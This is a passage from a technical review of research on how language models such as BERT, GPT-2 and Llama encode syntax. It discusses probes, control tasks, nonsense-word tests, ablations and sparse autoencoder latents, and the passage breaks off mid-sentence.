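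One prepositional phrase was also enough to mislead the probes. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link "moves" to both nouns and miss the link between "by" and "cat". Errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong ending. BERT-large, which reads text in both directions, did somewhat better than the other two models. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post accompanying the 2019 paper, had given a more favourable picture. It showed that subject and verb stayed close together in BERT-large despite several nouns between them, but only in a handful of example sentences.

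Sentences with nested clauses show that word distance matters more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost clause, "the fox protects", has the subject and verb that are closest together. Accuracy rose towards this clause despite its depth. The raw vectors did as well as either probe on it, probably because its subject and verb are adjacent.

The probes still did far better than guessing from word distance, so they do extract syntax, but the language models may or may not be the source of their errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most syntactic links in the training text join adjacent words, which would bias any probe towards neighbours. They also suggest that the models may encode syntax non-linearly or incompletely. Training a probe on sentences with an even spread of distances between linked words would help separate these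 explanations.

Probe accuracy also depends on the type of grammatical relation. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored a structural probe separately on 42 relations in five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. In BERT, objects were easier to recover than subjects. The probe did worst on relations that join two clauses, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Relative clauses and passive auxiliaries are about as rare but much easier to recover, so rarity does not explain the poor results.

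Across all relations in BERT, three properties accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that occur as heads. Accuracy was lower for relations with more varied heads, even after controlling for distance. This suggests that the information the probe reads is partly tied to particular words and not fully abstract. Distance does not fully explain the results for clauses either. When Vigneaux and colleagues compared relations at equal distances, several that attach one clause to another, including relative clauses, still showed similar patterns of accuracy and fell into the same group.

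### Whether a word's vector reveals its clause

A model might encode which words belong to the same clause even if a tree probe misses the link between two clauses. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT that also reads in both directions. They trained a small neural network to decide, from the vector of one token, whether the sentence contained a different target word, such as "house". They then applied the network to 40,000 sentences that did contain the target word. If vectors reflect clauses, the network should detect "house" more reliably from tokens in the same clause than from tokens at the same distance outside it.

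| Target word | Accuracy from the same clause | Accuracy from outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| often | 82.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |
| house | 83.7 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| wrote | 85.7 | 82.4 | 3.3 |
| big | 80.5 | 79.4 | 1.1 |

The figures are percentages for tokens up to eight positions from the target. The clause had an effect for all four words, but distance had a much larger one.

Kletz and colleagues first tested the word "not", whose scope is the part of the sentence it negates. In RoBERTa-large, probes detected "not" 2.6 points more reliably from tokens within its scope than from tokens outside it. The difference was larger for three of the four ordinary words they tested for comparison, so the apparent sensitivity to negation may be sensitivity to clauses, because the scope of "not" mostly coincides with its clause.

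Kletz and colleagues defined a clause roughly, as everything below the target's verb in the tree, including any embedded clauses. All of "The dogs that the cat chased slept" would count as one clause if "dogs" were the target. This rough definition probably makes the measured effect too small. But words in the same clause are more likely to be related in meaning, and a network could guess "house" from "roof" without any information about clauses. The experiment shows a modest effect of clause membership but doesn't show that the model marks where clauses begin and end.

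### Word order inside a Greek relative clause

In English, changing the word order of a clause usually changes who does what. Greek marks subjects and objects by case, so the order can change while the roles stay the same. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of Greek sentences that translate word for word as "the teacher that the student likes leaves" and "the teacher that likes the student leaves". In both, the student likes the teacher, but only the first has the canonical order, with the subject before the verb. The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B, a 32-layer Greek and English model, and the main test set had 128 sentences.

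The researchers split each sentence after the word for "that" and trained probes to tell the two orders apart. Before this point, decoding had to be at chance, because the two sentences of a pair are identical up to there and the causal mask hides the rest. It was at chance in every layer, which only confirms that the procedure works. After the split, decoding was above chance from the early layers on, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked on many others, which suggests that these layers share a format.

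A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did not transfer to earlier layers, where it classed 99.3% of the non-canonical clauses as canonical. Its coefficients also changed sign around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues infer that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than merely losing it.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The same probe also classed 98.0% of the canonical clauses as canonical, so it was giving nearly every clause the same label. A measure that does not depend on the probe's threshold was below chance as well, so the probe tended to rank the two orders the wrong way round in early layers. But the probes read only four summary statistics of the activations after the division (the mean, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape), not the vectors themselves. A reversal could simply mean that non-canonical clauses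 have, say, a higher variance than canonical ones in early layers and a lower variance in late layers. The order of the words after "that" was also enough to separate the two versions, so the probe did not need information about grammatical roles or clause boundaries.

### The depth at which syntax is most readable

Most of these studies find that syntactic information is easiest to detect in the middle layers, as does the wider literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 56 probing studies that report where this information is easiest to detect, and they name the middle layers most often. They usually describe syntax as more strongly encoded there, but not absent from other layers.

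| Study | Model | What the probe reads | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-base | links | 7 of 12 |
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-large | links | 15 of 24 |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | BERT-large | links with type and direction | 16 of 24 |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | links with type and direction | 16 of 32 |

The peak is at around 60% of the depth in BERT and around 50% in the two larger models that predict the next token. The probes for subjects and objects in multilingual BERT did best at a similar or slightly greater depth, in layers 7 to 10 of 12. Newer models follow the same curve. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. Recovery rose to a plateau in the middle of the network and then fell moderately,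 so much of the tree is still readable near the output. The best score for each model was between 56% and 67% of links. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that models process syntax before meaning, and partially confirms it.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) tested whether some parts of a syntax tree become readable at earlier layers than others, which a single peak for the whole tree cannot show. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. For each layer, it trained a structural probe on a weighted average of that layer and all earlier ones, then recorded how much each additional layer improved recovery. The expected layer for a structure is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements. If recovery is 40% at layer 0, 60% at layer 1 and 80% at layers 2 and 3, the improvements are 20, 20 and 0 points, and the expected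 layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 20)/40 = 1.5. Because each average includes all earlier layers, the method cannot show when information fades.

In both sizes of BERT, links within small phrases, such as the subject noun phrase, had a lower expected layer than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as building the tree from the bottom up. The order might also reflect distance, since links within a phrase are usually short, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words. In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth, so not all transformers show this order.

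No study has measured a separate peak for clause boundaries. The sentences in *Derivational Probing* contain only one clause, and Kletz and colleagues did not compare layers. The Greek study found a middle-layer peak for word order inside a relative clause, which is a different property. The closest evidence is the result on distant words. Because links between clauses tend to be long, that result suggests they become readable in later layers than links within a phrase, though they remain the hardest to recover.

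*Derivational Probing* also compared the timing of subject–verb links with BERT's choice of verb form. BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 of 1,000 minimal pairs and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, the main verb's links tended to form earlier in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large, than usual. These results are little evidence that the timing affects the choice, because there were only 16 and 17 failures and the two models showed opposite patterns.

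## Whether readable syntax is syntax the model uses

An accurate probe does not prove that a model represents syntax or uses it. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the vectors for little more than the identity of each word. Even if the vectors do contain syntax, the model may make its predictions without it. Most research does not settle whether the model uses the syntax. In the literature that *The Grammar of Transformers* reviews, 85% of probing studies report recovering syntactic information, but only 19% of all studies intervene on a model.

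### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise the labels of individual words. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "critic" might be labelled an object and "film" a subject wherever they occur. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its label.

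Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. A probe that scores 96% on real labels and 94% on random ones has a selectivity of 2 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model, despite being slightly higher.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older, non-transformer model, on two tasks: labeling each word's part of speech and finding its head in the dependency tree. For the control version of the second task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

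| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe far better at memorising. Cutting the layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. The tree task results are less reassuring because even the bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors through a single matrix, had low selectivity.

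Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer didn't encode grammar any better. A peak in probe accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show where a model encodes syntax best.

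Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks differ too much from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent label for unknown words.

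Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured selectivity in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. For inflection, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. For the identity of a word's base form, it was close to zero, even in early layers where linear probes scored 0.8 to 1.0. This low selectivity is partly an artefact of the measure, because the base form, like the random label, depends almost entirely on the written word, so a probe can do well on either task by memorising words. Linear probes were again more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

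For subjects and objects, selectivity addresses only one of the alternative explanations for a probe's success. A probe that detects whether a noun precedes its verb, or whether it is an agent, would do badly on random labels and so appear selective. The tests on nouns in atypical roles are more informative, because a probe that relied on memorised words would misclassify those nouns.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

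A tree probe might also use meaning to guess which words belong together. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, made "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They took annotated English sentences and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form, where one was available. "The critic praises the writers" might become "The blusk snerts the flomes". The tree, the word endings and words like "the" stay the same. They trained two probes on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested the probes on both ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences.

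The perceptron probe, which learns only to make the correct tree the shortest, recovered on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links from the nonsense sentences, but it still beat every baseline. With BERT, it scored 20.4 points higher than a probe on static word vectors combined with position vectors.

The structural probe performed worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between estimated and true tree distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

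Part of the accuracy on ordinary text therefore comes from meaning or from familiar words. It is harder to determine how much of the loss is due to the language models. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the loss may come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary sentences where meaning was a useful cue. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but the researchers had too few invented words for that.

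Tokenisation may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. When a model split a word into pieces, as is likely with invented words, the researchers used the vector of the first piece. GPT-2's causal mask keeps information about later pieces out of that vector, so it may lack the ending that marks a word as a plural noun or a singular verb. In BERT and RoBERTa, the first piece's vector can include information from the whole word.

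### Tree probes and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with more readable trees might make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) looked for this relationship in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured grammatical choices with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

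They trained three probes on newspaper text. One was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the vectors and rescales each coordinate, but otherwise has the same goal. The third, the head-word probe, picks each word's head from the other words in the sentence. To reduce the influence of word identity, the researchers subtracted each word's input vector from its vectors at later layers. They chose the best layer for each model, measured how many links the probe recovered from BLiMP's grammatical sentences, and fitted regressions that predict BLiMP accuracy from this score. Their regression fits correspond to the following correlations across the 32 models:

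| BLiMP sentences | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.54 | 0.62 | not significant |

Filler-gap dependencies connect a word like "what" to the place in a clause where it would normally stand, as in "what the critic praised". Anaphor agreement is the choice between forms such as "himself" and "themselves". Only the two correlations for anaphor agreement were statistically significant, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that they are spurious. As a control, they trained a probe to estimate how far apart words of the same part of speech are in a set of static word vectors, a distance unrelated to sentence structure. This probe's scores still significantly predicted accuracy on another BLiMP phenomenon,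 irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation among this many comparisons is weak evidence.

The non-significant results elsewhere could still reflect a real relationship. With 32 models, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57, which is consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

A correlation across models also does not show whether any one model uses its tree. Suppose three models all rely on an internal tree and pass about 85% of the pairs, but store the tree in different forms, so that a linear probe recovers 60%, 70% and 80% of the links. The probe score will not predict accuracy, although every model uses its tree. Conversely, if larger models had both more readable trees and better grammar, the correlation would be high even if none of them used the tree. The study does show that a probe score is a poor way to rank models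 by grammatical ability.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model. For four difficult sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that matters most for the choice, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of the sentences for most models. This is close to chance, since they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of sentences if each succeeded independently in 60%. But the match rate also depends on how often each succeeds. If a model passes 90% of the pairs and the probe finds the link in 50%, they can match in at most 60%, even if the model always uses the correct tree and the probe fails to read it half the time.

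The number of links recovered from the whole sentence was no better a predictor. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly higher on the pairs they passed than on the pairs they failed.

Probes for grammaticality itself track performance on BLiMP more closely. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) took vectors from the last layer at the final punctuation mark, and subtracted the mean for ungrammatical sentences from the mean for grammatical ones to get a single direction. The sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook. On BLiMP, this direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 13.4% of the sets for a model with 14 million parameters and in 94.0% for one with 14 billion. It did up to 13.4 points worse than the model's own probabilities at choosing the grammatical sentence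 in a pair for small models, and up to 6.9 points better for large ones. A model could have such a direction without representing a dependency tree, so the result does not conflict with that of Agarwal and colleagues.

All these comparisons are correlational. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on interventions instead. AlterRep also intervenes, by changing what a probe detects about relative clauses, and a study of clause-like units called phases does so with activation patching.

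### Brackets: readable directions and a single attention link

In natural text, researchers do not know in advance which information a prediction requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on nested brackets. In the sequence ( [ { } ] ), the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A closing bracket must match the innermost open bracket, so } is the only closing bracket that can follow ( [ {. Similarly, a speaker has to finish an inner clause before returning to the outer one.

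The models had two layers, each with one attention head, and vectors of up to 64 dimensions. They learned 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They predicted the right closing bracket in 98.2% to 100% of cases where the opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

For probes on the final vectors, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance in the tree. A linear probe on the same vectors identified the type of the innermost open bracket perfectly. The position of that bracket could also be read from the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket, compared with 1.3% if the weight were spread evenly.

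Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the distance probe used, and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for the model with 64 dimensions.

| Directions removed | Chosen by the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
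| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 95.9 |

The last row is uninformative because both conditions remove the entire vector. Removing up to eight of the directions chosen by the probe barely reduced accuracy. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, removing the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy at all. But blocking attention from the closing bracket to its opening bracket in these models reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

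The task explains much of this contrast. The type of a closing bracket depends only on the type of the innermost open one, so { must be closed by } at any depth. Depth affects whether the sequence may end or another bracket may open, but accuracy on closing brackets measures neither. To predict the closing bracket, the model must move the open bracket's type to the position where it makes the prediction, and the second layer has only one head that can do this. Random directions probably do more damage because they overlap with the directions that encode the type.

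Timing may explain the rest, because the probes read the vectors after the last block, when attention has already retrieved the bracket. The ablation seems to act at the same place, which would be too late to affect the retrieval. Sharma and colleagues therefore also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys that determine where the second layer attends. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. They conclude that attention probably uses the readable directions to find the bracket, even though the final prediction does not need them. However, they give no figures for removing random directions in this test, and doing so in the residual stream was very harmful.

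The experiment shows that the strongest few distance directions are unnecessary at one point in the computation, but the model may still use the rest of its encoding of distance. The distance probe could use up to 32 dimensions, so removing two may leave much of the information in place. Removing 16 or more did lower accuracy, though by widely varying amounts.

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of the study with subject–verb agreement. They trained the same small architecture on template sentences with one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, such as "the key to the cabinets near the door", followed by a placeholder for the verb. The model had to give the verb the subject's number. Four training runs with different random starting points reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, however many phrases intervened. In three of the runs, blocking the link from the verb to the subject in the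 second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy fell to chance only when the link was blocked in both layers.

This result replicates the finding that the attention link matters. It does not test whether the readable directions can be removed without harm, because Sharma and colleagues report no direction ablations for agreement. A probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, and the model must use that number somehow because it determines the answer. The result also does not show that the head identifies the grammatical subject, since attending to the first noun would probably work equally well.

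### Removing the heads that follow dependencies

Attention heads in larger models provide some evidence that syntactic links matter for behaviour. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) scored each head by how often a word's strongest attention link went to a word in a given syntactic relation to it. The relation could be a single syntactic link or a short path of them. In "He sat on the chair", a single link joins "sat" to "chair", and a path of two links joins "sat" to "on" through "chair".

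They then took the highest-scoring 10% of heads and flattened their attention. A flattened head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier tokens, except that the weight on the first token stays as it was, because models often place a large share there regardless of content. The head continues to contribute to the residual stream but no longer selects particular words. The researchers measured the effect on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a longer passage. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the losses in percentage points were as follows:

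| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-link path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B mostly showed the same pattern, although the gap between the chosen and random heads on LAMBADA was smaller in Llama. Heads chosen for links to relative clauses and other subordinate clauses also had a larger effect than random heads. Heads chosen for parataxis, the loose connection between clauses in sentences like "Just go here, it's simply amazing", did not.

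These models thus depend on heads whose attention follows syntactic relations, but they may not need those heads for syntax. The much larger losses on LAMBADA suggest that the heads help retrieve context more generally. Many may also just attend to nearby words. In GPT-2 XL, the best head's score for the two-link path fell from 0.711 to 0.566 when Sashida and colleagues excluded adjacent words. A head that scores well also tends to focus on particular words, so flattening its attention changes more than flattening a random head whose attention was already diffuse. A stricter control would flatten equally focused heads that do not follow dependencies.

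## Structure found without grammatical labels

A probe trained to find subjects can provide evidence only about subjects, because its labels fix the category in advance. The same vectors might support many other labels equally well, including some that no linguist would propose. Finding grammatical structure with a method that uses no grammatical labels is better evidence that the structure is prominent in the vectors. Researchers have looked for such structure in the latents of sparse autoencoders, in averages over similar sentences and in the way vectors change from word to word. They still need human categories to interpret the results, so some of the ambiguities of probing return at that stage.

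### Latents that track position

SAE training favours latents that activate rarely, but some activate on a large share of tokens. It was unclear whether these dense latents reflected anything in the language model or were artefacts of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model.

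The researchers tested whether SAE training itself had produced the dense latents. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the model's vectors at layer 25, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones still appeared. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's vectors, at least at this late layer. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's activation cannot be negative and an SAE therefore needs two latents to represent both directions along a line.

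Some dense latents track position. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and projected every token's residual-stream vector onto each dense latent's direction. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the projection and the token's distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the text. This correlation is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. They counted a latent as a position tracker if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

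| Distance from | Stands in for the start of | Where trackers are prominent |
|---|---|---|
| last period | the sentence | before layer 10 |
| last newline | the paragraph | before layer 10 |
| first token | the text | at all depths |

Unlike GPT-2, Gemma 2 has no learned position vectors, so it must work out the distance from the start of the text for itself.

A correlation above 0.4 does not show that a direction encodes a running count. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and a direction has one high value on the first few tokens and one low value on all the others:

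| Tokens with the high value | ρ with distance from the start of the sentence |
|---|---|
| first only | −0.38 |
| first two | −0.52 |
| first ten | −0.87 |

A direction that only marked the first two tokens of a sentence would pass the test.

The sentence and paragraph trackers are also hard to tell apart. Newlines usually follow periods, and latents that correlate strongly with one distance tend to correlate with the other. One latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences, which often open a paragraph. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents may mix two directions that are separate in the model, since SAE training does little to reward separating directions that are nearly always in use.

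They conclude that a paragraph tracker in layer 5 tracks real paragraph breaks rather than just counting from the last newline character. Its projection did not reset when they added newlines that only changed the formatting, though they illustrate this with a single latent.

These findings do not concern clause boundaries. "The critic that the writers admire praises the film" has two clauses but only one period, so a model could track the distance from the last period without detecting the inner clause. It is also unknown whether the model uses these directions. Sun and colleagues point out that predicting the period requires information about how far into the sentence the model is, but they report no intervention on the position latents.

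Another group of dense latents, mostly in early layers, responds to word class. Sun and colleagues compared these latents' activity with the part-of-speech tags of an annotated corpus. A broad class of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted the activity better than verbs alone, which predicted it poorly. The broad class scored about 0.8 for many latents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model seems to separate content words from all other words more than it follows the traditional parts of speech. No group in the study corresponds to subjects or objects, but Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and don't classify the sparse ones.

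Some sparse latents respond to the boundary itself. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes two in the small model SmolLM2. One activates on sentence endings such as periods and ellipses, and the other activates on a wider range of boundary markers. A language model wrote these descriptions from the 16 contexts that activated each latent most, so they may not cover weaker activations.

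### Averages of sentences with the same structure or meaning

Averaging is a simpler way to isolate what sentences have in common. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* applies it mainly to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence, which should largely cancel out the differences in meaning and leave the shared structure. To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages.

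The method uses part-of-speech labels to define what counts as the same structure, but no information about which noun is the subject or where a clause ends.

The researchers then removed each sentence vector's component along the structural or semantic average, rather than subtracting the average itself. For example, if two sentences with the same structure are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0). Removing the component along this average from a third sentence at (3, 2) gives (0, 2), which keeps only the coordinate in which the sentences differ.

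To measure the effect, they checked whether sentences that are close neighbours have counterparts that are also close neighbours. The similarity is 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. For sentences with the same structure, represented by their last six token vectors in order, the similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. For English paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer.

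The flat curve for structure differs from the middle-layer peak in most tree-probe studies, probably because the two methods measure different things. A word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone, so two sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence can look alike before the model has computed how their words relate. Sentences with the same sequence can also have different trees. The final phrase modifies the verb in "I ate the mango with a spoon" but the noun "twist" in "I liked the twist in the plot". The researchers checked samples and found that such mismatches were rare in their data, but the measure may still reflect the order of parts of speech more than the tree.

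Removing the structural average lowered structural similarity considerably. As a control, the researchers removed the average for a different, randomly chosen structure. This lowered similarity less in the early and late layers, but its effect was also strong in the middle layers, possibly because every average includes whatever all sentences have in common. When they represented each sentence by the mean of its token vectors, the control had a smaller effect at every layer, so those results are clearer evidence for a structure-specific direction.

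They also tested how well syntax and meaning can be separated. One test used a linear classifier to identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence. The other used cosine similarity to search for the correct paraphrase, and counted a success if it ranked among the top three candidates. The table gives the success rate at the best layer for each test.

| Average removed | Structure identified (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
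|---|---|---|
| none | 85 | 85 |
| the sentence's meaning | 85 | 66 |
| another sentence's meaning | 85 | 83 |
| the sentence's structure | 10 | 90 |
| another structure | 81 | 85 |

Structural information thus remains after meaning is removed, and the similarity measure gives the same result. Removing structure had a less clear effect on meaning. It made paraphrases easier to find, perhaps because paraphrases often differ in structure, but it also lowered the similarity between paraphrases on the neighbour measure, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing another structure did. The two kinds of information are therefore partly separable, but the tests give different results on whether meaning depends on the structural direction.

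Even in the central layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length. The separation applies to that part, in sentences of up to ten words. The researchers did not test whether removing either average changes the text the model produces.

They suspect that syntax lies in what changes quickly from token to token and meaning in what changes slowly, since averaging over tokens weakened structural similarity but strengthened similarity of meaning. A recent type of SAE makes such differences in speed measurable. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), each latent has a state h that combines its previous state with its current activation a:

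h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t).

Training sets λ separately for each latent. At λ = 0.5, the state halves with each token that does not activate the latent, and at λ = 0.99, halving takes about 69 such tokens. In Gemma 2 2B (layer 12 of 26) and Pythia-160M (layer 8 of 12), most latents were fast and a few were very slow. The slowest carried information about the text's topic. A probe that used only these latents identified the topic nearly as well as a probe that used latents Luo and colleagues had selected with labels. This fits the idea that meaning changes slowly, but it does not show that the fast latents encode grammar, because many of them may only respond to particular words.

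### The path of the vectors across a sentence boundary

If a model processes a sentence as a unit, its vectors might change in a characteristic way where one sentence ends and the next begins. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) looked for such a change in Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. They fed it whole stories and computed one vector h(t) for each word by averaging the vectors of its tokens, including attached punctuation. They then aligned the measurements to sentence boundaries taken from the corpus.

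They measured the jump between successive words as 1 − cos(h(t), h(t − 1)), where cos is cosine similarity. The curvature of the path at a word compares the step into it with the step out of it:

1 − cos(h(t) − h(t − 1), h(t + 1) − h(t)).

The curvature at a point is 0 if the path continues straight, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of 0 at the middle point. If the last point is (1, 1) instead, the curvature is 1.

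The jump was largest at the first word of the new sentence, which was also the hardest word to predict. Curvature rose just before the end of the sentence, fell to its minimum at the last word and then rose again. He and colleagues interpret the straighter path as a sign that the sentence's representation is settling as its grammatical relations are completed.

The averaging may explain some of the straightening. Suppose the vectors of neighbouring words are at right angles to each other and have length one. The steps into and out of a word contain its vector with opposite signs, which makes the curvature 1.5. At the end of a sentence, the word's vector is averaged with the vector of the period. If these two are also at right angles, the squared length of the average is only 0.5, and the curvature changes as follows:

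| Word | Curvature |
|---|---|
| in the middle of a sentence | 1.50 |
| second to last | 1.58 |
| last, averaged with the period | 1.33 |
| first of the next sentence | 1.58 |

This reproduces the rise before the boundary and the drop at the last word, even though the calculation uses no grammatical information. Real vectors are not all at right angles to each other, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Repeating the measurement on single tokens would show how much of the straightening remains.

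He and colleagues found that a single word's path through the layers is also more direct at the end of a sentence. This measure excludes neighbouring words but includes the period's own path. In a regression, knowing whether a word ended a sentence improved the prediction of both kinds of curvature well beyond a prediction based on the number of open dependencies, the effort needed to complete them and the word's similarity in meaning to its context. It improved the prediction of the jump and of surprisal only a little. The stories kept their punctuation, so the extra effect could be a response to the period rather than to the completed sentence. The researchers measured the curvature between words at the last layer, where the vectors are about to become next-token predictions, so it is not evidence about the middle layers.

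### Grammar outside what a model can put into words

A larger set of latents gives a rough idea of how much of a model's representation concerns such low-level structure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) separates representations that a model can readily put into words from all others. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving a vector along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later in the text. To compute the directions at layer ℓ, the researchers average the effect of small changes in a vector at position t on the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions t':

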